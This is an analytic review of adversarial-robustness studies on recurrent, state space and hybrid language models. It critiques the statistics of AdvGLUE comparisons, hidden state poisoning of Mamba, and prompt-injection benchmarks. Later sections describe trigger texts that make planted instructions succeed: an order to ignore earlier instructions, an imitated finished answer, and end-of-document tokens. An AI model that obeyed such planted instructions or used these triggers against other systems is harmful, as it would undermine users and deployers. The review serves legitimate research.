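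Two of Fan and Tao's results count against unfamiliarity as the main explanation for the ranking. MatMul-Free LM has no softmax attention either, and its ternary weights make it even less like BERT, yet attacks succeeded only 3% less often against it than against Transformer++. GLA's largest gain was on the human-written examples, where selection played a smaller part. Two thirds of the human-written examples in the test set come from fixed templates.

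The main exception is the 193 examples from ANLI, which Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Adversarial NLI*. Annotators wrote them to fool BERT in the first round and RoBERTa in the next two. Phang and colleagues found that RoBERTa scored well below chance on the later rounds, while most other models scored close to chance. But ANLI can't account for GLA's whole lead over Transformer++. If Fan and Tao's examples had the same mix as the test set, GLA would have had to beat Transformer++ by 58 points on ANLI to produce that lead, and no model that Wang and colleagues tested got more than 29% of the ANLI examples right.

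### How large is the sampling error?

A different set of equally hard sentences would have given slightly different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a model with accuracy p on n independent sentences, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

The table applies this formula to AdvGLUE's public development set and hidden test set. Standard errors and leads over Transformer++ are in percentage points.

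| Task | Examples, development / test | Standard error, development / test | GLA's lead | MatMul-Free LM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 148 / 1,420 | 4.0 / 1.3 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| QQP | 78 / 422 | 4.5 / 1.9 | 1.3 | −0.4 |
| QNLI | 148 / 968 | 3.5 / 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| MNLI | 283 / 1,864 | 2.7 / 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

On the development set, every lead is smaller than the standard error of a single score, and the difference between two scores is even less certain. If each model had been tested on its own set of 148 reviews, the standard error of the SST-2 difference would be 5.6 points. With sets as large as the hidden test set, it would be 1.8 points, so GLA's 3.7-point lead would be about twice the standard error and fairly unlikely to be chance. MatMul-Free LM's leads would still be within the expected variation.

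The published scores aren't enough to tell whether Fan and Tao used the development set or the hidden test set, because a single run on either full set couldn't produce all the scores. The development set has 148 reviews, so 96 correct answers give 64.9% and 97 give 65.5%, but GLA's reported score is 65.2%. The hidden test set has 422 QQP examples, so 338 correct answers give 80.1% and 339 give 80.3%, but Transformer++'s reported score is 80.2%. Fan and Tao may have averaged several runs or used only some of the examples.

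GLA's 15-point lead on the human-written examples is more likely to be real. The development set should contain about 83 of these for the four tasks, which would make the lead more than twice its standard error. With the test set's 747, the lead would be almost seven times its standard error. However, many of the examples come from the same few templates. A model that handles one example from a template correctly will probably handle the others too, so these examples provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones.

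The same problem affects the automatic examples. The SST-2 test set has 1,262 automatically altered reviews, but they come from at most about 785 originals, so some reviews must appear in more than one version. A careful analysis would treat all versions of one review as a single unit.

### Why the comparison needs paired tests and repeated training

Both models answered the same sentences, so a paired test can compare them using only the sentences that exactly one of them got right. Suppose GLA has six more correct answers than Transformer++ on 148 sentences, roughly the lead that Fan and Tao report. If GLA alone was right on six sentences and Transformer++ alone on none, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only 3% of the time. If the counts were 20 and 14, it would occur 39% of the time. Fan and Tao's table of accuracies would be the same in both cases, so the individual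 predictions are needed to tell which is closer to what happened.

Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that benchmarks need enough statistical power to detect the differences that matter. MatMul-Free LM's average lead is about half a point. An unpaired comparison would need roughly 64,000 examples to make that lead twice its standard error, and a paired comparison would need about 16,000 if the two models disagreed on 10% of them. AdvGLUE has 4,674 examples for these tasks.

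A paired test accounts only for random variation in which test sentences were chosen. Training results also vary with the random seed, which determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights, so two runs of the same model can make different mistakes. If five runs of Transformer++ scored between 58% and 66% on SST-2, GLA's 65.2% would be unremarkable, even if a paired test showed a clear advantage for that one trained version of GLA. Each architecture needs several fine-tuning runs, and ideally several pre-training runs, though these take far more compute.

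### Are the altered sentences still valid?

Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that around 90% of the generated examples changed the meaning or misled human annotators, but their own filtering figures don't support this. For word-level attacks, filtering removed 78% to 85% of the examples before any person saw them, because they transferred poorly or changed too many words. People rejected only another 10% to 14% of the total, but that was between half and 71% of the examples they saw, so validity is still a serious problem for these attacks.

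The filter removed the worst cases, but some of the remaining examples are doubtful. In one pair of Quora questions, an attack changed "influenced your life" to "infected your life", yet the pair is still labelled as having the same meaning. On the altered SST-2 reviews that passed, a randomly chosen annotator agreed with the majority 87% of the time. Since at least four of the five annotators had to agree, this suggests that only about a third of these reviews had unanimous labels.

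Doubtful examples may also reward the wrong behavior. A model that fails to detect the change from "influenced" to "infected" will keep its original answer and get credit for robustness, while a model that detects it may change its answer and lose credit.

Hauser and colleagues report an even higher figure, that 96% to 99% of word-substitution attacks change the meaning, but it is based on people's ratings of individual word changes rather than complete attacked texts. For each of four attacks, people saw 100 word changes in a short context and rated on a seven-point scale whether the meaning stayed the same. Only 24% of TextFooler's changes, and 3% to 13% of those from the other attacks, scored above 5, the point for "somewhat agree".

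Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted an attack as valid only if every change was valid. If each change independently has a 24% chance of being valid, the chance that the whole attack is valid is 24% with one change, 6% with two, and 1.4% with three. Averaging over the number of words TextFooler changed in each attack, they estimated that about 4% of its attacks were valid. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that the changes aren't independent but think the estimate is, if anything, too high.

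This standard is much stricter than asking whether the label is still correct. Replacing "wonderful" with "funny" changes the meaning of a film review but usually leaves it positive. AdvGLUE's annotators judged the label, and they accepted about 37% of the TextFooler examples they saw for SST-2, which had already been filtered to those with at most 15% of their words changed. The 96% to 99% figure is a good reason to doubt that these attacks preserve meaning, but it doesn't imply that nearly all of AdvGLUE's labels are wrong.

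### The case for attacking each model directly

A fixed test set can miss a model's weaknesses because adversarial examples may be very rare. Suppose ten words in a review can each take five forms, including the original. The review then has 5^10, or about 9.8 million, possible versions. If one in a million changes the model's answer, there are about ten adversarial examples. A random sample of 1,000 versions would almost certainly contain none, while a search guided by the model's scores might find one quickly.

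Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, found a similar contrast in BERT. On long film reviews, their attack succeeded more than 89% of the time while changing only 4.5 words on average. Yet in more than 90% of the cases they examined, random substitutions left the answer correct with a probability above 0.9. Examples made to attack another model are better chosen than random ones, but they still weren't found by searching for the tested model's own weaknesses. Athalye and colleagues' attacks on image classifiers showed how much that search can matter.

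A practical first step would be to run TextFooler separately on GLA, MatMul-Free LM and Transformer++. TextFooler considers up to 50 replacements per word, so attacking a 20-word review would take at most about 1,000 runs of the model, plus 20 to rank the words. Attacking all 872 SST-2 development reviews would take fewer than 900,000 short runs per model.

Direct attacks would have to use the same reasonably strict rules for replacing words on every model. When Hauser and colleagues required replacements to be closer in meaning to the original, the success rate of one attack on BERT fell from 65% to 16% on news articles. People would also have to check the labels again for each model, since each would produce its own set of examples. Direct attacks therefore take more work than a fixed set, which needs checking only once.

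Testing every example on all three models would also show whether unfamiliarity explains the ranking. If GLA is more robust than Transformer++, it should make fewer mistakes on examples made against either model, and direct attacks should fail more often against it. If GLA only benefited from unfamiliar examples, its advantage should disappear under direct attack, and examples made against GLA should fool it more often than they fool Transformer++.

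## What happens when recurrent models are attacked directly?

AdvGLUE's main weakness is that most of its automatically generated examples came from searches against transformers. Attacking the tested model itself avoids this problem. Researchers have directly attacked LSTMs, state space models that classify images, and language models with Mamba layers. The recurrent models rarely did better than transformers and often did worse, but most of the comparisons have flaws as serious as those in Fan and Tao's.

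### Older attacks on LSTMs

An LSTM computes its gates from the current token and the previous hidden state, whereas GLA and Mamba use only the current token. Results for LSTMs are therefore only weak evidence about newer recurrent models.

*On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models* (Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) tested attacks on an LSTM and two versions of BERT, one of them small and not pre-trained. The attacks replaced one word in each of 100 Yelp reviews that all three models had classified correctly. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

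| How the attack chose the change | LSTM | BERT without pre-training | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word, random replacement | 1.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Synonym from a list | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| Word with the most or least attention | 62 | 35 | 17 |
| Most influential word, any replacement | 79 | 53 | 52 |
| Most influential word, replacement close in embedding | 78 | 53 | 50 |

In every row of the table, the attacks succeeded less often against both versions of BERT than against the LSTM. But the third row shows only the best attention-based attack on each model, so it doesn't show that replacing the word with the least attention worked more often against BERT without pre-training (32%) than against the LSTM (16%). Pre-training can't explain all of BERT's advantage, because the version without it also resisted most of the attacks better than the LSTM, even though its clean accuracy was lower (87.3%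 compared with 90.7%).

However, the LSTM also had an attention layer. Replacing the word that layer weighted most fooled the model 62% of the time, so some of the model's weakness may have come from how it used attention rather than from its recurrence.

Many of the altered reviews also had doubtful labels. When people labeled the examples from the last attack in the table, they chose the original label for 68.8% of those made against BERT but only 52.1% of those made against the LSTM, which is close to chance. Multiplying each success rate by the share of original labels gives about 41% for the LSTM and 34% for BERT. This rough correction reduces the gap from 28 points to about 6.

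In machine translation, Hsieh and colleagues tried to force a chosen word into the output by changing at most three words of the input. They succeeded 27.5% of the time against an LSTM and 10.5% against a transformer. But they trained the LSTM themselves and downloaded the transformer already trained, so the two models differed in more than architecture.

In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) ran a similar attack that almost always forced one chosen word into an LSTM's translation or summary. They say its success rate was 17% lower against a transformer, but give no table for this. The transformer split words into smaller pieces and the LSTM did not, which could have affected the success rate.

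Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) found in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* that the result depends on how the text is changed. They used gradients to choose three replacements per sentence and measured how much of its quality score the translation lost. They trained both architectures on the same data, once with whole words and once with word pieces. The table shows the percentage lost, averaged over translation from Czech, German and French into English.

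| Permitted replacement | LSTM, words | Transformer, words | LSTM, word pieces | Transformer, word pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 25.5 | 25.0 | 26.3 | 24.8 |
| Same word with letters swapped | 24.2 | 22.2 | 19.2 | 17.7 |
| One of the 10 nearest words in embedding | 15.3 | 19.8 | 16.1 | 18.7 |

The transformers lost slightly less than the LSTMs when the attack swapped letters, but more when it substituted words with similar embeddings. The second comparison isn't perfectly equal, because each model has its own embeddings and so its own nearest words. With word pieces, these substitutions changed the source sentence somewhat more for the transformers. But with whole words in French, the source sentences changed about equally, and the transformer still lost 18.6% against the LSTM's 15.2%.

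The number of changes can also matter. Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Model Robustness with Text Classification*, developed word-replacement rules on a convolutional network and then applied them to an LSTM and DistilBERT. One replacement lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 3 points and DistilBERT's by 1 point, but three replacements lowered both by a little over 4 points. This tested whether attacks transfer between models, so the results are weaker evidence about either model's own weaknesses.

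### State space models and the strength of the attack

*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on small image classifiers that read a picture one pixel at a time. Four of them (S4, DSS, S5 and Mamba) used state space layers without attention. The fifth, Mega, adds attention to a simple recurrent layer. The paper didn't test a plain transformer.

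The first attack, PGD-10, follows the model's gradient for ten steps and may change every pixel slightly. After ordinary training on MNIST's handwritten digits, Mamba kept 25.5% accuracy under this attack and S4 kept 4.6%. The second, AutoAttack, combines four stronger attacks, one of which uses no gradients. It reduced both models to about 0.1% accuracy.

Tested only with PGD-10, Mamba would have seemed more than five times as robust as S4. Its collapse under AutoAttack could mean that its gradients were a poor guide for PGD-10, or simply that ten steps were too few. Qi and colleagues report only the combined result of AutoAttack's four attacks, which doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

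Adversarial training produced an even more misleading result. One common method, PGD-AT, trains a model on images altered by PGD. After this training on MNIST, S4 correctly classified 99.9% of images attacked with PGD-10, but only 53.3% of unaltered images and 0.3% of images attacked with AutoAttack. Because S4 did better on PGD images than on unaltered ones, it probably learned to recognize traces of the attack. PGD alters each image to increase the model's error on the correct label, so the alterations can reveal that label. Qi and colleagues similarly suggest that the models fitted spurious features.

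A second method, TRADES, trains on clean images and adds a penalty when the model's predictions differ between a clean image and its altered version. It worked much better on MNIST. The next table shows percent accuracy under AutoAttack after adversarial training.

| Model | MNIST, TRADES | CIFAR-10, TRADES | CIFAR-10, PGD-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 89.0 | 30.6 | 30.9 |
| DSS | 89.5 | 32.6 | 31.7 |
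| S5 | 81.2 | 26.6 | 28.9 |
| Mamba | 53.0 | 29.9 | 33.1 |
| Mega (with attention) | 11.1 | 37.5 | 25.8 |

In experiments by Qi and colleagues, adding attention to a recurrent model helped or hurt depending on the data and the training method. Mega, which adds attention, had the highest clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after both kinds of training, and the highest accuracy under AutoAttack after TRADES. But after PGD-AT it was the least robust of the five models, and on MNIST its accuracy under AutoAttack was close to chance. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that attention gives the best balance between clean accuracy and robustness.

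Mega also suffered from robust overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on attacked training images while getting worse on attacked test images. During PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, Mega's test accuracy under PGD-10 peaked at 40.5% after 39 passes through the data, then fell to 30.7% by the end of training.

### Do output errors stay bounded or explode?

To explain these results, Qi and colleagues derive limits on how far an attack moves the output of a single state space layer. They state that the average squared change in the output lies between

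μ² c₁ Σ_j [Π_(i<j) |λ_i^min|] (C_j B_j)²

and

c₂ M Σ_j [Π_(i<j) |λ_i^max|] (C_j B_j)².

Here μ is the average change to an input, and M is a limit on the average squared change. λ_i^min and λ_i^max are the smallest and largest gate values at step i. B_j sets how strongly an input enters the memory, C_j sets how strongly the memory affects the output, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Each new step adds a term to both sums, so the limits rise as the sequence gets longer.

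In S4, DSS and S5, the gates and weights are the same for every image. Qi and colleagues argue that the lower limit on error therefore prevents adversarial training from eliminating it, while the upper limit keeps it from growing out of control. Mamba computes its gates and weights from the input, so it can escape the lower limit, but they argue that it can also lose the upper limit, letting its error grow out of control.

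The argument about the lower limit is weaker than it looks. If an attack brightens some pixels and darkens others by the same total amount, μ is zero, so the limit is zero. Training can also reduce the limit by shrinking B and C, although this would weaken the layer's response to clean images.

The explanation for the explosion appears to contain a mistake. Mamba computes the strength with which a new input enters its memory from a step size Δ:

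B̄ = (ΔA)⁻¹ (exp(ΔA) − 1) ΔB.

A new input enters weakly when the step size Δ is very small. Qi and colleagues conclude instead that B̄ grows without limit as Δ approaches zero, because its first factor does. But the second factor shrinks at the same rate, which cancels that growth. With A = −1, B = 1 and Δ = 0.01, the three factors are −100, about −0.00995 and 0.01, so B̄ is about 0.00995.

The limits also contain only one set of gates and weights, but Mamba would have a different set for an altered image than for the original. Halloran and colleagues' stability theorem has the same gap.

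Qi and colleagues compared the signals inside each trained model for clean and attacked images, and found that the state space layers increased the difference, by more than 40-fold in Mamba trained with TRADES. But other parts of the model reduced the difference again, and Mamba ended up about as robust as S4 on CIFAR-10 (29.9% against 30.6%). A large increase in error inside one layer therefore doesn't necessarily make the whole model less robust.

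Attention was among the parts that reduced the difference. After PGD-AT, it removed more than 90% of it on training images but only about 60% on test images, which fits Mega's robust overfitting. The researchers wondered whether the useful part of attention was simply its ability to rescale the output according to the input. They added a small layer that does only this:

new y = σ(L₁(y)) * y + σ(L₂(y)),

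where L₁ and L₂ are learned linear functions and σ is a simple nonlinear one. With this layer and TRADES training, DSS rose from 32.6% to 37.6% under AutoAttack, level with Mega, and from 65.1% to 69.4% on clean images. With PGD-AT, however, the same version of the layer lowered DSS's accuracy under AutoAttack from 31.7% to 28.5%, although two other versions raised it.

The TRADES result is encouraging for efficient models because the added layer doesn't compare every pair of positions. But all of these findings concern tiny image models and changes too small to replace a word.

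### Overwriting a recurrent memory

Le Mercier and colleagues designed an attack for recurrent language models, which they call hidden state poisoning. An attacker places a short passage, the trigger, between important information and a question about it. The trigger is meant to push the information out of the model's fixed-size memory before the question arrives.

The idea follows from Mamba's state equation:

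h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t.

The current token x_t helps set both A_t, the gate on the old memory, and B_t, the weight on the new content. Suppose every token in a trigger keeps at most a fraction ρ of the memory, where ρ is below one. After L such tokens, the size of what remains of the old memory is at most

ρ^L |h|,

where |h| is its original size. If the last token adds content of size m, this new content is larger than the remains of the old memory once

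L > log(|h| / m) / (−log ρ).

For example, suppose the old memory has size 10 and the new content has size 1. Four tokens are enough when ρ = 0.5, but it takes 22 when ρ = 0.9 and 230 when ρ = 0.99. A short trigger therefore works only if some tokens make the model forget quickly.

The derivation doesn't show that such tokens exist in a trained model, and it applies equally to harmless text, which also weakens the memory of earlier text. Even if the new content is larger than the old memory, the old information isn't necessarily gone. If the old memory has shrunk to 0.6 and the new content has size 1, later layers may still be able to read the old memory.

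Le Mercier and colleagues found six-token sequences that nearly overwrote the memory of Mamba's first layer. After the most effective one, that layer's state pointed in almost the same direction whether or not an informative passage had come before (cosine similarity of 0.997, where 1 means the same direction). But most sequences optimized for this effect did less damage to the model's answers than sequences written by hand. Overwriting the first layer is therefore not enough to erase the earlier information from the whole model.

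### The retrieval test

To measure forgetting, Le Mercier and colleagues used 120 abstracts of recent machine-learning papers, each with two true-or-false questions. In each trial, the model read one target abstract, then either a trigger or nothing, then other abstracts, and finally the questions. They tested seven handwritten triggers, which require no access to the model's weights, on all 120 abstracts.

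They report a skill score, which is accuracy above chance divided by the most it could be:

skill = (accuracy − 50%) / 50%, or zero if accuracy is below 50%.

The table below converts these scores back to percent accuracy. The figures for Mamba-2 and Nemotron come from trials that included a reminder, before the questions, to remember the target abstract. The other figures come from trials without the reminder.

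| Model | Type | No trigger | Average of seven triggers | Worst trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | recurrent | 62.1 | 54.5 | 50.8 |
| Mamba-2-2.7b | recurrent | 55.8 | 56.7 | 52.9 |
| Pythia-2.8b | transformer | 51.7 | 52.6 | 50.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | transformer | 100 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | hybrid | 100 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | hybrid | 94.6 | 96.3 | 84.2 |

Mamba's skill fell from 0.242 to an average of 0.091, a relative loss of 62%. The underlying drop was 7.6 percentage points, which is a large relative loss because Mamba had little skill to lose. This version of the test also produced the largest loss. The average loss was about 46% across all four versions, which added a warning at the start, a reminder at the end, both, or neither.

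The effect is still unlikely to be due to chance. Across the four versions combined, Mamba answered 61.5% of 960 questions correctly without a trigger. Five of the seven triggers lowered accuracy by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points, and each drop was statistically significant after correction for testing seven triggers. The other two lowered it by less than 2 points, and neither drop was significant.

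A reminder raised Mamba's accuracy without a trigger to 63.8% and reduced the average loss from 7.6 to 5.5 points. The warning to ignore any later command to forget lowered accuracy without a trigger to 59.6%. Le Mercier and colleagues suggest that the extra text acted as noise. Its position at the start may also have mattered, since Mamba tends to favor recent text.

### Does the comparison with transformers hold up?

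Pythia is a poor control for Mamba, even though the two models have the same size and training data and neither was fine-tuned. Without a trigger, Pythia answered only 51.7% of the questions correctly, which is close to chance, so a trigger could hardly have made it worse. Le Mercier and colleagues report that the triggers improved its skill by 41%, although the scores in their results table imply 59%. Either figure amounts to about one percentage point of accuracy.

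The researchers added SmolLM3 to address this objection. It answered every question correctly without a trigger and almost every question with one. But it had also learned to follow instructions, and the task was very easy for it. A trigger could considerably weaken such a model's understanding of an abstract without causing it to get a true-or-false question wrong.

Le Mercier and colleagues argue that Mamba's losses must come from its architecture because a transformer near the bottom of the scale and one at the top were both unaffected. But scores in the middle are the easiest to disturb, and no transformer in the test had one. Jamba, which consists mostly of Mamba blocks, was also at the top, and the same triggers hardly affected it. So a high score predicts resistance in this test just as well as having only attention layers does.

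They acknowledge that they couldn't make the symmetrical comparison with an instruction-tuned Mamba of similar size because they knew of no public one. They could still make the questions harder until SmolLM3 scored around 62%, or give Pythia a task it can do.

It is also uncertain whether Mamba lost the information. In a larger set of trials, the most damaging trigger imitated an answer from the model saying that it had deleted the earlier text. This trigger lowered the score by 7.5 points, while a version saying that the model had kept the text lowered it by 5.4. The claim of deletion therefore contributed little, as expected if the tokens themselves overwrite the memory.

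An equally plausible explanation is that text in the form of an answer suggests that one exchange has ended and another has begun, so earlier material no longer matters. A transformer could make the same mistake, and Pythia's scores are too low to show whether it does. The numbers are also small, since 7.5 points is 18 of 240 answers and 5.4 points is 13. The researchers also picked out the worst of 108 triggers, which tends to exaggerate its effect.

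To determine whether a trigger does its damage through Mamba's recurrent state, researchers could run the model on an abstract followed by the trigger, replace its hidden states with those from before the trigger, and then continue with the question. If the lost accuracy returned, the damage would lie in the recurrent state.

### What the inside of the model shows

Le Mercier and colleagues looked for signs of the attack in Mamba's roughly 64 layers, or blocks, and found them in blocks 28 to 37. The larger the output of these blocks just after a trigger, the lower the model's score. They report a correlation of −0.97 for block 29, where −1 would be a perfect straight line.

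The published numbers don't reproduce the reported correlation. The block-29 values and the scores averaged over the four versions of the test have a correlation of only about −0.2. Excluding the trigger that produced the largest output, which was one of the two that barely harmed Mamba, changes the correlation to about −0.8. The reported figure may come from other trials.

That trigger also made a simple method of extracting the model's answer cut off the first letter, which turned "True" into "rue" and gave an accuracy of zero. With correct extraction, accuracy was 59.7%. Le Mercier and colleagues found and explained this error, and excluded 38 further triggers with the same problem. Near-zero accuracy on a task with two possible answers can indicate a scoring error, since even a model that retained no information should get about half the answers right.

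In follow-up work, they trained a detector called CLASP on the outputs of such blocks. They report that it identified documents with triggers in a résumé-screening test with an F1 score of 99.3%, a measure that accounts for both missed and false detections. The score was 91.6% for triggers with an unfamiliar structure. An attacker who knew about the detector might find triggers that avoid it, so it also needs to be tested against attacks designed to evade it.

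### Mamba-2

Mamba-2 splits its memory across parallel units called heads, each with a single gate value. A token that brings this value close to zero clears the head's entire memory, whereas different parts of the memory can fade at different rates in the original Mamba. But an attacker must clear many heads to erase all of Mamba-2's memory, which could make a good trigger harder to find.

Three of the seven handwritten triggers lowered the model's accuracy, by at most 3 points, and one raised it by 7.5 points. Le Mercier and colleagues then tested 95 triggers tailored to the model, and 37 of them reduced its skill score to zero.

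They describe this as total collapse. Accuracy fell from 55.8% to just below 50%, or to about 46% with the worst trigger. The model originally answered roughly 134 of 240 questions correctly, and losing 14 of those brings it to 50%, which is enough for a score of zero. So many triggers had this effect that chance alone probably doesn't explain it, although many of them were close variants of one another. The test shows that Mamba-2 can lose the little skill it had, but not how much a more capable Mamba-2 would lose.

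### Do attention layers protect hybrids?

A hybrid's attention layers can access earlier text that its recurrent layers have lost. On the retrieval test, Jamba and Nemotron resisted most handwritten triggers. Nemotron has 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers, about twice Jamba's proportion of attention layers.

One trigger lowered Nemotron's accuracy from 94.6% to 84.2%, but it barely affected Mamba and made Mamba-2 more accurate. This difference is hard to explain if the trigger works by clearing recurrent memory. The trigger is an instruction to ignore the preceding information, and Nemotron's accuracy may have dropped because it was trained to follow instructions.

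Another trigger, which contained a special token that marks the end of a document, reduced Jamba's skill to zero and brought Mamba and Pythia to chance. It didn't affect SmolLM3 or two instruction-tuned Llama transformers. With the token alone, Nemotron's accuracy rose from 94.6% to 97.9%.

Le Mercier and colleagues treat this as a mixed failure because special tokens can disrupt attention too. Pythia's drop is weak evidence for that, since it was already near chance. But an end-of-document marker has a learned meaning that could make a model of any design ignore earlier text. Applications can also remove such tokens from untrusted text.

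Something other than the attention layers may have protected the hybrids from the other triggers, since both models are larger than Mamba-2.8b, more capable and tuned to follow instructions. Removing or disabling attention layers in one hybrid, while keeping its accuracy on clean text comparable, would test their role more directly.

### Prompt injection in larger models

Le Mercier and colleagues also tested whether trigger-like text makes planted instructions more effective. They used an existing prompt-injection benchmark with tasks such as sentiment analysis and spam detection, and compared Jamba with two transformers, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. The table gives the attack success value, from 0 to 1, for different kinds of text placed before the planted instruction.

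| Preceding text | Jamba | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Special characters such as line breaks | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| An order to ignore earlier instructions | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| An imitation of a completed answer | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| All three combined | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

With the combined text, success against Jamba rose from 0.49 to 0.74. Against the smaller Llama it rose from 0.40 to 0.51, and against the larger Llama it fell from 0.27 to 0.17. Le Mercier and colleagues call these results clean evidence of a weakness specific to state space models.

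The separate rows don't support such a clear division. Imitated answers caused most of the damage to Mamba in the retrieval test, so they are the closest match to hidden state poisoning here. They raised the success value by 46% for both Jamba and Llama 70B, which has no recurrent memory, though Jamba's absolute increase was larger (0.22 against 0.13). An order to ignore earlier instructions raised success by about a quarter for both Jamba and Llama 8B. The fall for Llama 70B came from that same order, which seems to have made the model more cautious or cancelled the planted instruction.

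The three models also come from two companies and differ in training data and instruction tuning. Jamba was the easiest to attack even without any preceding text intended to clear its memory. The two Llama models share a type of architecture but responded in opposite ways to three of the four kinds of text, so differences this large can arise between models with the same type of memory.

In this benchmark, an attacker with simple text and no access to the model can make planted commands succeed against Jamba about three quarters of the time. That matters to anyone who deploys Jamba, whatever the cause. Attributing the result to its Mamba blocks would require comparing a hybrid and a transformer with the same training.

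### Could an attacker overwrite the memory of GLA or MatMul-Free LM?

The state equation suggests that the two efficient models in Fan and Tao's comparison would differ in how easily an attacker could overwrite their memories, but Le Mercier and colleagues tested neither model.

MatMul-Free LM replaces part of its old state with new content at every token. A single token that produces a gate of 0.01 would overwrite almost all of a layer's memory, keeping only 1% of the old state and adding the new content at 99% strength.

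GLA's gates are biased towards keeping old memory, which makes it slower to erase. The model takes the sixteenth root of each raw gate value, so a raw value of 0.01 becomes 0.75. Eight such tokens would reduce the old memory to a tenth of its size, and sixteen would reduce it to a hundredth. An attacker could erase it faster only with tokens whose raw gate values are much closer to zero.

Both calculations cover one layer and assume that the attacker can find suitable tokens. Researchers could check that assumption for the first layer of trained copies of the two models by computing the gate that each word in the vocabulary produces. For higher layers, they would need to run the models on real text, because the gates there also depend on the surrounding words.
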